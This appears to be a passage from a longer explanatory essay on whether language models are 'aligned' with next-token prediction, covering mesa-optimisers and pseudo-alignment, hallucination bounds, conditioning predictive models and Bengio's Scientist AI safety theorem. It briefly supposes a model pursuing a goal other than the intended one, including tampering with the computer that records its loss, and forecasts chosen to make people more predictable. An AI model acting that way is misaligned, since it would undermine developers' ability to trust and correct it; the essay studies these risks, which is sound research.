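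The trained model may itself be an optimiser, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly by a criterion represented inside it. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Whether a model is an optimiser depends on its internal workings and not only on its behaviour.

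A base objective is outer-aligned if it matches what the programmers want, and a model is inner-aligned if its mesa-objective matches the base objective. For a chatbot, next-token prediction is not outer-aligned, because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following instructions helpfully and safely. A model could still be inner-aligned with next-token prediction.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the door-seeker still goes to a door, but the red-seeker goes to a red object. The door-seeker is robustly aligned, while the red-seeker is pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective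 on past training data but not on all the data it may encounter later.

Strictly, these terms apply only to mesa-optimisers. A model that copies the corpus counts is a lookup table, and Hubinger and colleagues write that a table which learns each output separately will never be a mesa-optimiser. They suggest that predicting people might require something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another, which could make mesa-optimisers more likely in models trained on human text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists next-word prediction among the kinds of training that can produce a mesa-optimiser, and adds that the mesa-optimiser's objective has to match the training loss only on the training data.

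People also use "aligned with its training objective" more loosely, for any model that performs well on the base objective wherever they use it. This sense is easier to check because it doesn't require finding a goal inside the network. But both senses require a base objective that distinguishes good performance from bad on new prompts.

The maze objective can be evaluated in any maze, even one with blue doors, because a program can check whether the agent has reached a door. The pretraining loss, −log q, can be computed only when the prompt has an actual next token. There is one if the prompt is the beginning of an existing document, but not if someone has just typed it into a chatbot.

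### Four answers about GPT-3

In an online debate about GPT-3's base objective, the person who raised the question considered four answers.

If GPT-3's objective is simply to predict the next word, the loss has a value wherever there is an actual next word, including in documents that GPT-3 never saw. We still need to decide how to weigh a good prediction in one context against a bad prediction in another. These weights wouldn't matter for an agent that reaches the door in every maze, because it is the best agent however often each maze occurs. But no realistic predictor is best in every context, so which predictor is best depends on the weights.

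The objective might instead be to predict the next word as if the prompt came from typical internet text of 2019. This covers many new prompts, but someone has to decide what is typical. Weighting each page, each word or each visit equally would give three different distributions. GPT-3's training didn't determine which of these to use, because it used one particular collection of text.

A third possibility is to predict the next word as if the prompt were a random sample from the collected dataset, with each source weighted as the developers chose. This comes closest to what the developers intended. The last possibility is to adjust the dataset and its weights to match the text that GPT-3 actually processed. The difference can be noticeable. In the *OPEN-1B* run, for example, about 11 percent of the collected text had no effect on the model. Another participant objected that "training data"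 already means the text a model saw, and the questioner agreed that they disagreed only about wording.

The two answers based on the dataset fit the training best, but they don't define good or bad performance on prompts outside the dataset. By their standard, GPT-3 can't do badly on a new prompt, so pseudo-alignment is impossible by definition. An objective that covers new prompts makes pseudo-alignment possible, but it requires a distribution that training never specified.

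*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats any objective used for learning as a proxy for what people want, consisting of a loss function and a data distribution. Even with the right loss function, a model that does well on the chosen distribution may do badly in the situations people care about. The paper therefore proposes using many proxies, each with its own loss function, distribution and acceptable level of loss, and testing models on proxies not used in training. This would give a developer a definite standard for new prompts, but the developer would still have to choose the distributions, because the pretraining loss doesn't specify them.

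### Living without an answer

One participant accepted that the objective doesn't evaluate predictions outside the training data and saw no problem with this. If GPT-3 never trained on a text, there is no fact about what training signal it received on it. We can only ask what signal it would have received if the text had been in the dataset.

This hypothetical question has a good answer for a held-out document, because the document fixes the next token and therefore the loss. But for a prompt that nobody has continued, we would have to invent the continuation first. If we added "yes" to the prompt, training would make "yes" more probable, and likewise for "no".

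The questioner suggested keeping the terms "inner alignment" and "pseudo-alignment" while admitting that the base objective is ambiguous. We can list several reasonable versions of the objective and ask whether a model might be misaligned with all of them. Anyone who expects a model to pursue exactly what it was trained for has to say whether that is accurate prediction in general, accurate prediction of the dataset, or a low recorded loss. A model that pursued a low recorded loss might tamper with the computer that records it. The ambiguity might even be a reason to worry, because if each of these goals would have led to the same behaviour in training, we can't assume that the model has the one we prefer.

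This argument is sound, and it is the same as the argument about red doors, but it doesn't show that the model has any of these goals. A model can reduce its loss during training and write coherent text without searching for ways to do either.

Hubinger has since suggested asking about a model's "training story" instead of its base objective. *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a reader's summary of Hubinger's essay, presents training stories as a way to develop and evaluate proposals for training safe systems. A training story describes the kind of model the developers want and gives reasons to expect that training will produce it. Developers of language models usually don't want a system whose goal is low cross-entropy. They hope the model will generalise in some more useful way, so learning that it doesn't pursue low cross-entropy would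 tell them little about whether they got what they wanted.

A critic worried that training stories would make it easier for people to fool themselves. Anyone who uses the older terms has to admit that low cross-entropy is different from human values, but a developer with a training story can say that the model simply does what they intended. A defender replied that people in the field already tell themselves such stories, and that writing them down exposes the weak points.

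Training stories avoid the dilemma for some aims. If the aim is that the model never reveals a user's password, we can judge its response to any new prompt without a distribution over prompts. We can't do the same when the aim is that the model predicts text well, because that aim doesn't specify which text.

### One prompt and two populations

Suppose models A and B give identical probabilities in every context in the corpus, so they have the same training loss. They differ on a prompt that the corpus doesn't contain: "Did the plumber fix your tap? Answer yes or no." Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and model B gives the reverse.

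Now suppose the prompt occurs ten times in a population of customer reviews, and "yes" follows it seven times. Model A's average loss on these ten cases is

−0.7 log₂ 0.9 − 0.3 log₂ 0.1 = 1.10 bits

In a population of complaints to a consumer website, the prompt also occurs ten times, but "yes" follows it only twice.

| Population | "Yes" follows | Loss of model A | Loss of model B | Lowest possible loss |
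|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 7 times in 10 | 1.10 bits | 2.37 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Complaints | 2 times in 10 | 2.69 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.72 bits |

Model A is better on the reviews and model B on the complaints. In general, if "yes" follows the prompt with frequency r, model A's loss minus model B's is (1 − 2r) log₂ 9, so A is better whenever r is above 1/2.

If we combine the populations, which model does better depends on the proportions we choose. With equal amounts, "yes" follows 45 percent of the time, and model B has the lower average loss, at 1.58 bits to model A's 1.90. With three times as many reviews as complaints, "yes" follows 57.5 percent of the time, and model A has the lower loss, at 1.50 bits to model B's 1.97.

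The two models have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to decide which one is aligned. We could call model B pseudo-aligned because it matches the base objective on the corpus but does badly on customer reviews. Someone who had the complaints in mind could also call model A pseudo-aligned.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee much about any one prompt either. If the prompt accounts for one in a million positions in a population of reviews, choosing model B instead of model A raises the average loss by about 0.0000013 bits per token. A developer who measured only the average wouldn't notice the difference, even if the prompt mattered a lot to the people who used it.

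### What would count against alignment?

Each of the four readings of the target gives "aligned" a different meaning, in the looser sense of doing well by the objective.

| Target | An aligned model | Evidence that a model isn't aligned |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | Comes close to the lowest possible loss on the corpus | A much higher loss on the corpus |
| A population | Comes close to the lowest achievable average loss on a specified body of text | A rival with a much lower loss on a random sample of that text |
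| A generating distribution | Gives each token roughly the chance it has | Outcomes in many similar cases that would be very improbable if the model's probabilities were the chances |
| A credence | Gives each token roughly the probability that a specified reasoner would | A prediction that this reasoner would reject, given the same evidence |

If the target is the corpus, models A and B are equally aligned, and so is a model that has memorised the corpus and produces noise on all other text. By the same standard, a Pythia model is misaligned if it spreads probability over many tokens after a phrase that has only one continuation in the corpus. Yet most people would call that prediction sensible and the memorising model a failure.

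As with the corpus, a predictor that had memorised the whole population would have the lowest possible loss, but no developer could train it without having all the text. A fairer meaning of "lowest achievable" is the lowest loss that anyone could achieve by training on the same corpus. Nobody knows what that loss is. Tests can show that another predictor does better, but they can't show that no better one exists.

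A generating distribution is harder to test, because no finite set of outcomes can strictly rule out a probability between 0 and 1. A "yes" to the plumber question would favour model A's probability over model B's by a factor of nine. If the same prompt occurred 100 times and "yes" followed 70 times, the factor would be 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸. But most long prompts never recur, so we have to pool prompts that seem similar, and choosing which ones to pool is the reference class problem again. The test also can't distinguish a chance from a stable frequency in a population.

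If the target is a credence, we have to know whose. A reader who is 70 percent confident of "yes" expects a loss of 1.10 bits from model A and 2.37 from model B. A reader who is 20 percent confident expects 2.69 from A and 0.79 from B. Both readers can be reasonable, so the same model can be aligned with one and misaligned with the other. Outcomes can change the readers' minds, but to check directly whether the model matched what a reader believed beforehand, we have to compare its predictions with the reader's. When the reader considers the order of some examples irrelevant, the tests of exchangeability make part of this comparison by checking whether the model's predictions also ignore that order.

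### Failures on which the readings agree

The readings disagree most about rare and new prompts but agree about common strings. A model that gave almost no probability to the usual continuations of a very common string would have a higher loss on the corpus and on any population that resembles it. Its predictions would also be far from any plausible chances and from the beliefs of anyone who had read the corpus.

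They also agree, with one exception, about held-out text from the same shuffled file. Suppose a developer shuffles ten million documents, trains a model on nine million and tests it on the rest. If the model memorises the training documents and gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability elsewhere, its loss on the test documents will be 15.6 bits per token, much higher than the loss from using a table of word frequencies.

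If the target is the whole file, it includes the test documents. If the target is a larger population, a model could in theory fail on the test documents and succeed on the rest, but training on the file gives no reason to expect that. Someone who believes in a generating distribution will conclude that the model hasn't learned that distribution. Anyone who doesn't know the result of the shuffle must treat the test documents as exchangeable with the training documents, so they can't expect uniform guessing to predict them well.

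The exception is the strictest version of the corpus reading, which counts only the documents the model processed. Under that version, the memorising model is perfect. This seems a better reason to reject that version as an account of what developers want than to accept memorisation.

A test on held-out text also doesn't require anyone to decide which new prompts matter, because the shuffle determines which prompts are tested. The test therefore can't distinguish model A from model B if they disagree only on prompts that don't occur in the file.

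### Predicting text, estimating events and answering questions

People often call a language model misaligned when its output is false. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes three things a model's probabilities could be meant to match: how people would continue a text, how often events happen in the world, and which response would be best.

Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time, but people who write about its tosses mention heads 75 percent of the time. A good predictor of their text gives "heads" a probability of 0.75, while a good estimate of how the coin behaves is 0.6. Someone who wants to guess as many tosses correctly as possible should always guess heads, and will be right 60 percent of the time. If they guessed heads at random on only 60 percent of the tosses, they would be right 0.6 ×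 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time.

Wagner and Abend cite an earlier finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. They also imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in proportion to what people believe, so that it answers "round" 80 percent of the time, "flat" 10 percent of the time and "unsure" 10 percent of the time. If people really do write this way, both models have succeeded at predicting text, and the failure is one of outer alignment, because the pretraining loss rewards likely text while users want true answers.

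The plumber example shows how easily a model can do better on one of these aims and worse on the other. Suppose plumbers fix 95 percent of taps, but mostly dissatisfied customers write about it, so "yes" follows the question in only 20 percent of the relevant texts. Model B then predicts the text better, although Model A is closer to the frequency in the world and "yes" is the best guess about a tap chosen at random. Only the comparison on text bears on whether a model is aligned with next-token prediction.

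Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often overlook these distinctions. For example, when one gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability it assigns to "are" should reflect how often people write "are" there. When one instead asks it which word is most likely to come next, the probability that it answers "are" should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. Some researchers had treated a difference between the two probabilities as a defect. Similarly, a model whose developers want accuracy above all should always give the most likely date of birth for a person, even if that date is only 60 percent likely to be right. The probability that the model produces the date then doesn't measure how confident one should be in it. Wagner and Abend think the most suitable way to measure that confidence is to ask the model to state a probability in words, though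 this method has practical problems.

Their account of best answers fits an instruction-tuned model better than one that has only been pretrained. A pretrained model processes a question like any other context. If 80 percent of the people who answered such a question wrote "heads", the loss is lowest when the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.8, not 1. Wagner and Abend mention that people tend to add randomness to their choices even when making predictions, so mixed answers like these are probably common.

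They also assume that a single persistent distribution underlies text, which they concede is "probably an oversimplification". Their distinctions hold without this assumption. One can use the frequencies in a specified collection instead and still find that writers mention heads more often than the coin lands heads.

### Has pretraining solved inner alignment?

In 2025, a participant in an online discussion of AI safety argued that inner alignment might now be basically solved, because developers can align a model through pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a rating system scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the ratings are too generous to some kind of bad answer, the model tends to learn to give such answers. In pretraining, the model imitates a fixed collection of examples, so there is no rater whose errors it can exploit. If 99 percent of the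 examples show good behaviour and 1 percent bad, a capable model should behave well about 99 percent of the time. Developers could therefore add many examples of good AI behaviour to the corpus, label good and bad behaviour, and have the model generate text that fits the "good" label. On this view, the remaining problem is the familiar one of putting together a good dataset.

Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a fixed corpus doesn't reward a model for discovering a rater's mistakes, which is a real advantage. But the 99 percent figure is an average over text like the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 equally common kinds of context, and its examples show bad behaviour in every case of ten kinds and good behaviour in all the others. A model that imitates them perfectly behaves well 99 percent of the time but always behaves badly in those ten kinds. A user who chooses the right prompts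 could get bad behaviour every time.

The argument is weakest on new prompts, which are what inner alignment is about. Its proponent limited the claim about proportions to text inside the training distribution, and accepted that the examples may not determine a single correct behaviour in sufficiently novel situations. A change in circumstances could then reveal that the model's goal was never quite the intended one, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. A critic similarly argued that a model can generalise wrongly even from very good training data. After some of these objections, the proponent rephrased the claim as a question.

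Another critic doubted that developers could do without reinforcement learning, because imitation may not be enough for tasks nobody has done before, and companies were already using reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics. If developers train a pretrained model further by other means, evidence about pretraining applies only to the model they started with.

None of this shows that pretrained models have hidden goals. A model may do badly on new text because it learned too little. Calling the poor performance an inner alignment failure adds a claim about the model's internal workings that the loss can't support.

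### Forecasting a model from its training data

Some people leave alignment aside and use the training data to forecast what a model will do. They estimate which facts the model has learned and how well it can reason, then ask what the best prediction would be, given that knowledge and ability, if the prompt came from the training data. Suppose the prompt is half of a school student's proof and already contains two mistakes. They would forecast that the model will make more mistakes, even if it could prove the theorem correctly, because students who make two mistakes usually make others.

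A supporter of this method reported that it generally works well for GPT-3, and that thinking more carefully about the training data can explain many apparent errors. But forecasters can explain almost any output if they can revise their account of the data after seeing it. The method is much more informative when they write down their forecast first.

In Izzo's experiments with Pythia, someone who thought loosely about "what the training data are like" would have predicted the models' behavior better than someone who took the pretraining loss literally, since the models were closer to the ordinary counts than to the window-initial ones. But the same loose approach would probably have predicted a good match after the Java fragment "private String", where the largest model was far from the counts. The longer contexts in training may explain this mismatch, but that explanation came after the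 result.

On a new prompt, forecasters also have to decide which training texts it resembles. Those who think the question about the plumber resembles customer reviews will expect "yes", and those who think it resembles complaints will expect "no". Running the model can show which forecast was right. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, its prediction is closer to the frequency in the reviews, but that doesn't make the reviews the population it was supposed to match.

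## Which claims about an ideal predictor need a true distribution?

People who forecast GPT-3's output are reasoning about an actual model. Others reason about a perfect predictor of text, so they don't have to consider how well training worked, but they still have to specify what it predicts perfectly. Some of their conclusions hold whether the target is a true distribution, a corpus, a population or somebody's credences, and some depend on which of these it is.

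### Invented birthdays

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods, such as the wrong birthday for a real person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on how often a pretrained model will do this, even if its training text contains no errors.

They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E. The training distribution p gives all its probability to valid strings. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that the model gives to errors. They then use the model as a classifier, which labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test strings are half draws from p and half errors picked uniformly at random. If the classifier mislabels a share m of them, then

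err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the calibration term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that p gives to them.

The proof splits 2m into two parts. The first is the share of errors above the threshold. Each of these errors has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share is at most the model's total probability for them. The second is p's probability for the strings below the threshold, which exceeds the model's probability for those strings by at most δ. Those strings are the remaining errors and at most |V| valid strings, each with a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones add at most |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

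For example, one person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and mislabels the valid half of the test, so m is 1/2. Since no string is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

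A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, if we count that response as valid. If the training text always gives a date, the model's δ is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all strings above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the expected loss is the model's total probability above the threshold minus p's total, so its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have a δ near zero once training has found a minimum.

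Kalai and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error rate for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. The bound depends on the share of training examples whose question occurs only once. If that share is 20 percent, and there are 100 million examples and 364 wrong answers per question, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus δ, with probability at least 99 percent. With only 10,000 examples, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative.

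The first bound still holds if the target is the corpus, because it holds for any p without errors. But a perfect predictor of an error-free corpus reproduces it and never gives a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model that matched p exactly would make no errors either. So the argument concerns a calibrated predictor that has seen too few examples, rather than an ideal predictor, and it depends on questions from outside the corpus.

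Those questions don't have to come from a true distribution. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), assumes i.i.d. training data, but the main idea needs only exchangeability. Suppose someone considers every order of N training questions and one new question equally probable. The probability that the new question didn't occur in training is then the expected share of the N + 1 questions that occur exactly once. Either random draws from a finite population or exchangeable credences would justify this symmetry.

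The second bound also assumes that each correct answer was picked uniformly at random. This assumption describes the credences of someone who has no idea when a person was born, and who therefore expects a guess at the birthday to be wrong 364 times in 365. It does not describe the birthdays themselves, which are already fixed and which nobody picked at random.

The size of the bound still depends on a population of questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that users won't ask about topics in the same proportions as they appear in the training text, and suggest that errors may then be more common. Errors could also be less common if users mostly ask about people as famous as Einstein.

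Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why hallucinations survive later training doesn't use a distribution over text. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so it is best to guess whatever the test taker believes. They propose telling test takers to answer only above a stated confidence, such as 90 percent, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. Someone who is 80 percent confident would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, and would do better to abstain.

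### Does perfect prediction lead to omniscience?

Some people used to expect that next-token prediction alone would eventually lead to superintelligence. A model has to learn arithmetic to continue "5 + 4 =", so they reasoned that it would have to solve AI alignment to continue "The solution to alignment is:". In 2025, a critic replied that pretraining only brings a model closer to the distribution of text on the web. Since the web contains no solution, a perfect predictor would continue with what people usually write, such as a statement that nobody has found one.

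The critic added that better prediction could make a model less capable. Children learning English often say "goed" before they learn the exception. A partly trained model might similarly generalise beyond the people it imitates, then lose this ability as it matches their text more closely.

The limit of prediction depends on what is being predicted. A perfect predictor of the corpus would simply memorise it, while a perfect predictor of a population of text could contain only what is in that population. If someone solves alignment in 2040, the solution will be in the population of all text written up to 2050, but nobody could learn it just by sampling text from 2025.

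Predicting even ordinary text accurately can require abilities that its writers didn't need. Someone who writes "At noon the thermometer showed" only has to read the thermometer, but a predictor has to forecast the temperature from the text so far. The loss therefore rewards superhuman weather forecasting, even if no web page displays it. If the target is the credence of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, the best forecast might be much better than any meteorologist's.

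The critic considered a similar possibility, that a good enough reasoner might infer far more from the web than any of its writers knew, because text is evidence about the people and events that produced it. But many hypotheses about those causes fit the same text, and without experiments even a perfect Bayesian might remain very uncertain. The critic also described the target both as the distribution of web text and as a Bayesian posterior, but only the first description makes it obvious that an ideal predictor would be limited to predicting what people write.

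The critic's distinction between predicting text and finding the truth still holds without a true distribution, as it did in the example of the biased coin.

### A textbook from 2050

A different context might elicit better text. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and several co-authors examined this approach, which they called conditioning predictive models. It involves finding a context whose most likely continuation is useful work by humans, such as good research on AI safety. They warned that the most likely continuation might instead be the output of a dangerous AI system.

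Suppose the context is "This textbook, published in 2050, explains how researchers solved alignment." Nobody has written such a textbook, so it isn't clear which facts would make one continuation more probable than another.

If the sentence never occurs in the corpus, the corpus counts can't be used to predict what follows it. The sentence might occur a few times in a population of present-day text, but only in fiction or in experiments with prompts. The same critic made this objection in 2025, pointing out that openings of this kind on today's web come mostly from discussions of prompting and from very strange forums. A perfect predictor of today's text would continue the sentence as those sources do.

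A generating distribution doesn't remove the ambiguity either. The chance of a continuation given that these words appear in a document differs from its chance given that the document really is a textbook from 2050, and the model receives only the words. Suppose a reasoner thinks that one in a thousand documents with this opening is genuine. Adding a detail that is 100 times as common in genuine documents as in the others raises the probability that the document is genuine from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, and a second, independent detail of this kind raises it to 91 percent. But someone has to know which details to add, and the critic suspected that finding enough of them could take nearly as much knowledge as deriving the answer directly. No detail will help if the reasoner is certain that a collection from 2026 can't contain a textbook from 2050.

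A subjectivist can still say what they would expect a genuine textbook from 2050 to contain. De Finetti interpreted a conditional probability as the price of a bet that both sides cancel if the condition isn't met. A corpus from 2026 won't contain such a textbook, so both sides would cancel every bet on its contents, and no outcome could show that the price was wrong.

Conditioning may still be a useful way to get text from a model. But the claim that an ideal predictor would produce the right textbook requires either a true distribution that covers documents nobody has written or a particular reasoner whose expectations count as right.

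### Separating claims from facts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, proposes asking a system what is true instead of what people would write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the mathematics for this system, called Scientist AI. The paper gives requirements for the system but not a finished implementation.

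Its training data would distinguish claims from facts. A web page stating that the Earth is flat would become a record that a named source made this claim at a certain time. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would appear as facts.

The system would also have to estimate the probability that each recorded claim is true. Whether a claim is true is a latent variable, one that the data don't show directly. A component called the Explainer would propose other latent variables that might explain why someone made the claim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio says that the system needn't conclude that the Earth is flat even if many people claim it is. It could find a better explanation for their claims, such as that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

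Users would ask their questions in the form reserved for facts. They could still use the system to predict text by asking it whether a document continues with a particular token.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts with a prior P₀ over causal models, which are programs that specify how some facts depend on others. Shorter programs get more weight. Conditioning on the dataset D gives the target

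Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

for each statement y, given other statements x. The training objective is zero only when the system's answers match Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues distinguish Pₙ from P*, an unknown "true" probability measure that they also assume to exist. The target itself is therefore a credence, and P* matters only for whether that credence is accurate.

### How much depends on the prior

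Suppose the only evidence about some plumbers is their customers' reviews, 20 percent of which state that the plumber fixed the tap. One theory is that these plumbers fix 20 percent of taps and all their customers are equally likely to write a review. Another is that they fix 95 percent, but dissatisfied customers are 76 times as likely to write one. Both theories fit the reviews equally well, so even a million more reviews with the same proportions wouldn't favour either.

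Which of the two theories is more probable depends on the prior. If there are no others, and the second is three bits shorter in the language used to measure length, it is eight times as probable as the first. The probability that a plumber fixed a randomly chosen customer's tap is then 0.87. If length is measured in another language, in which the second theory is three bits longer, the probability is 0.28, and both values are correct posteriors for their priors.

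Better data can remove the disagreement. If someone inspects ten taps chosen at random and finds that nine work, the second theory becomes about 77,000 times more probable relative to the first. The answer is then nearly 0.95 in both languages.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the data will be informative in this way as the dataset grows. They also assume that at least one causal model in the prior is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives P*. These assumptions are about the world, so their claims about long-run accuracy rely on a true distribution.

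Part of the accuracy claim holds without a true distribution. By the regret bound for mixtures, a posterior that gives weight to every program will predict the records nearly as well as any short program, even if none of the programs is true. But the bound covers only outcomes that eventually appear in the records, so if nobody ever inspects the taps, neither 0.87 nor 0.28 will ever be scored.

To a subjectivist, a posterior is correct only in the sense that it follows from the prior and the data by the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a similar sense, and accept that an honest answer can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. They want the prior to be broad and neutral, but to a follower of de Finetti, deciding which prior is neutral is itself a judgement.

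Frequencies in a corpus or population of text can't replace the posterior, because they measure only what people write about plumbers. We could answer the question with frequencies from a population of taps, but someone would have to inspect the taps to find them.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an earlier version of the proposal, argues that without causal assumptions or experiments, no amount of data can reveal the right causal model. The reviews show that this is true of some data, but the prior can supply causal assumptions, and the dataset can include the results of other people's experiments. A reader replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. The author answered that a system relying on what people had already written about causes would only be indexing knowledge, not doing science.

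The post also doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. Bengio and colleagues now use natural language, and would have the system express doubt about a statement's meaning as uncertainty in its answer. They argue that a statement's intended meaning will usually explain more of the data than a distorted one, because a meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations and measurements. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question.

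A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Scientist AI, also worried that a superintelligent system could choose among several world models that fit the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers. An exact posterior leaves no such choice, because it averages over the world models using fixed weights. But an actual system would only approximate the posterior, and the approximation might favour one of the models.

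### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the system from acquiring goals of its own. Training must not reward or select a version of the system for its answers' actual or expected effects on the world. The system can predict those effects, but causing them never improves its score. If developers later observe some of the effects, they may add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run.

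Their main theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by grouping all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the starting parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, no band can have a dangerous share above C × R. The probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a million.

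A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. The calculation includes a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold answers that seem too risky.

The theorem doesn't show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harms require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies, with 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000.

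They give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, one misconception could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million had that misconception, the share would be at least 10^−6. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, but concede that dangerous predictors could share other features that training happens to favour.

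The theorem doesn't need a true distribution, because it measures harm by Pₙ and the proof would work with any other specified credence. For the system to be safe in the actual world, Pₙ also has to reflect the relevant dangers, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate question. Someone with a different prior could accept the proof and still expect the system to cause harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building a dangerous agent. In the comments on the 2025 proposal, a defender argued that agents still differ importantly from oracles, which only answer questions. An agent's outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, whereas an oracle's are selected by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't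 depend on how people will use them. The defender set aside self-fulfilling predictions as an exception.

### Predictions that change the text

Suppose a phone keyboard predicts the next word and suggests the more probable of two words, "plumber" and "handyman". Without a suggestion, 60 percent of people would write "plumber". If the keyboard suggests "plumber", 90 percent write it. If it suggests "handyman", only 20 percent write "plumber" and the rest write "handyman".

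Let f(q) be the probability that someone writes "plumber" when the keyboard's forecast for that word is q. The forecast is self-consistent if

f(q) = q

so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. There are two self-consistent forecasts here. A forecast of 0.9 makes the keyboard suggest "plumber", which 90 percent of people then write. A forecast of 0.2 makes it suggest "handyman", and 20 percent write "plumber".

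In some cases, no forecast is self-consistent. If people disliked the suggestions and wrote the other word 80 percent of the time, a forecast above 0.5 would lead to a frequency of 0.2, and a forecast below 0.5 would lead to 0.8. A forecast of exactly 0.5 would fail too, because the keyboard has to suggest one of the words, so the frequency would still be 0.2 or 0.8.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. For the first keyboard, this gives a single answer, 0.6. But if the keyboard used this forecast, it would suggest "plumber", and 90 percent of people would write it. The forecast would then be wrong about what people actually write.

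Bengio and colleagues' later paper treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the system can predict. The posterior can then contain a separate answer for each forecast that someone might publish. If more than one forecast is self-consistent, the software around the predictor chooses between them by explicit rules that people can check, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest.

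Leaving this choice to training would be risky. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the keyboard's average loss is 0.47 bits per word with the forecast of 0.9 and 0.72 bits with 0.2. A developer who kept whichever version had the lower loss after release would therefore select the one that made people more predictable. Bengio and colleagues' rule against using the effects of predictions in training forbids selecting versions this way.

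The corpus stays the same whichever forecast the keyboard uses, because people have already written it. But the frequencies in a population that includes future messages depend on the forecast, and so does any process that generates those messages. A person's credences can give a probability for each case, 0.9 if the keyboard suggests "plumber" and 0.2 if it suggests "handyman", but they don't determine which word the keyboard should suggest.
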